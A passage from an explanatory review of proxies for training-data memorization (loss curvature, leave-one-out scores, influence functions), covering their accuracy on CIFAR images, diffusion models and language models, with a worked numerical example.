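These numbers look better than they are, because cosine similarity is not a correlation. Suppose a quarter of the images have a memorization score of 1 and the rest have 0. A proxy that gave every image the same value would still reach a cosine similarity of 0.5. The results for the most memorized images mean even less, because their scores are probably all close to 1, in which case the same proxy would get a nearly perfect result. A rank correlation would be much more informative.

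Curvature may be the better measure in some of the cases where it disagrees with Feldman and Zhang's scores. In networks trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels, such as the same photograph filed under both "girl" and "baby". These images did not stand out in Feldman and Zhang's scores. Garg and colleagues suspect that the networks used for those scores had not trained long enough to memorize the images fully, and that the duplicates had made the scores unreliable.

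Another, simpler reason is probably that a network can't give the same picture two different labels. If it is equally likely to output either label after training on both copies, an IN model at a 70% inclusion rate gives the label under test about 65% of the time. The memorization score then can't exceed 0.65, which keeps such images out of the top ranks.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether curvature could find wrong labels they had planted. With 1% of CIFAR-100 labels changed, a mislabelled image had a higher curvature than an unchanged one 90.9% of the time. With 10% changed, this fell to 84.3%, about the same as for an existing method. Finding wrong labels is useful, but it is easier than reproducing leave-out scores, since planted errors are among the most heavily memorized examples.

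*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) provides a more direct check by computing true leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images. Feldman and Zhang's subset method tracked these scores closely. A proxy based on the point in training after which the network always labels the image correctly closely tracked the subset scores, which is indirect evidence that it tracks the true scores too. The true scores were rough, though, because they relied on only one network trained without each image and one trained on the full dataset.

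Researchers have used similar signals to predict which training images are most exposed to membership inference. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) measured how widely each CIFAR-10 image's loss varied during a single training run. An attack with many reference models could identify, at a low false-positive rate, 61% of the images that this method ranked in the top 1% for exposure. The sets of images that such attacks identify as exposed overlap only partly, so no substitute could match them all.

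A proxy can also agree with the leave-out score overall but fail to reflect how the scores change with network size. Lukasik and colleagues tested two proxies, and both had this problem.

In diffusion models, Sule and colleagues used curvature to track memorization across the whole model. During training, the curvature around training images rose along with the frequency of the most often copied image. The curvature around validation images was lowest at about the time memorization peaked. Memorization could not be detected from the loss on validation images alone.

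### Influence functions

Influence functions, an older statistical tool, estimate how a model's parameters would change if one example were missing from its training data. The approximation is

θ₋ₓ ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, x),

where θ stands for the trained parameters, N is the number of training examples, ∇L(θ, x) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around θ. Scoring the example with the adjusted parameters gives an estimate of the missing OUT performance.

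The formula works well for simple models. Suppose the model is the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and one of them is 10. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for that number is 5 − 10 = −5. The formula estimates that removing the 10 would lower the average to 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The exact answer is 40/9, or about 4.44.

According to Lesci and colleagues, the approximation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), that the curvature described by H is positive in every direction, and that training has reached the lowest point. Language models typically meet none of these conditions, so the estimates can be strongly biased. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also reports that the estimates are less accurate in deep networks, partly because of errors in estimating H.

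Influence functions need no retraining, but they still take a lot of computation for large models. With 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, so practical versions need further approximations. The formula also assumes that training is complete, so unlike the checkpoint method, it can't show when a model memorized a text or how quickly the effect faded.
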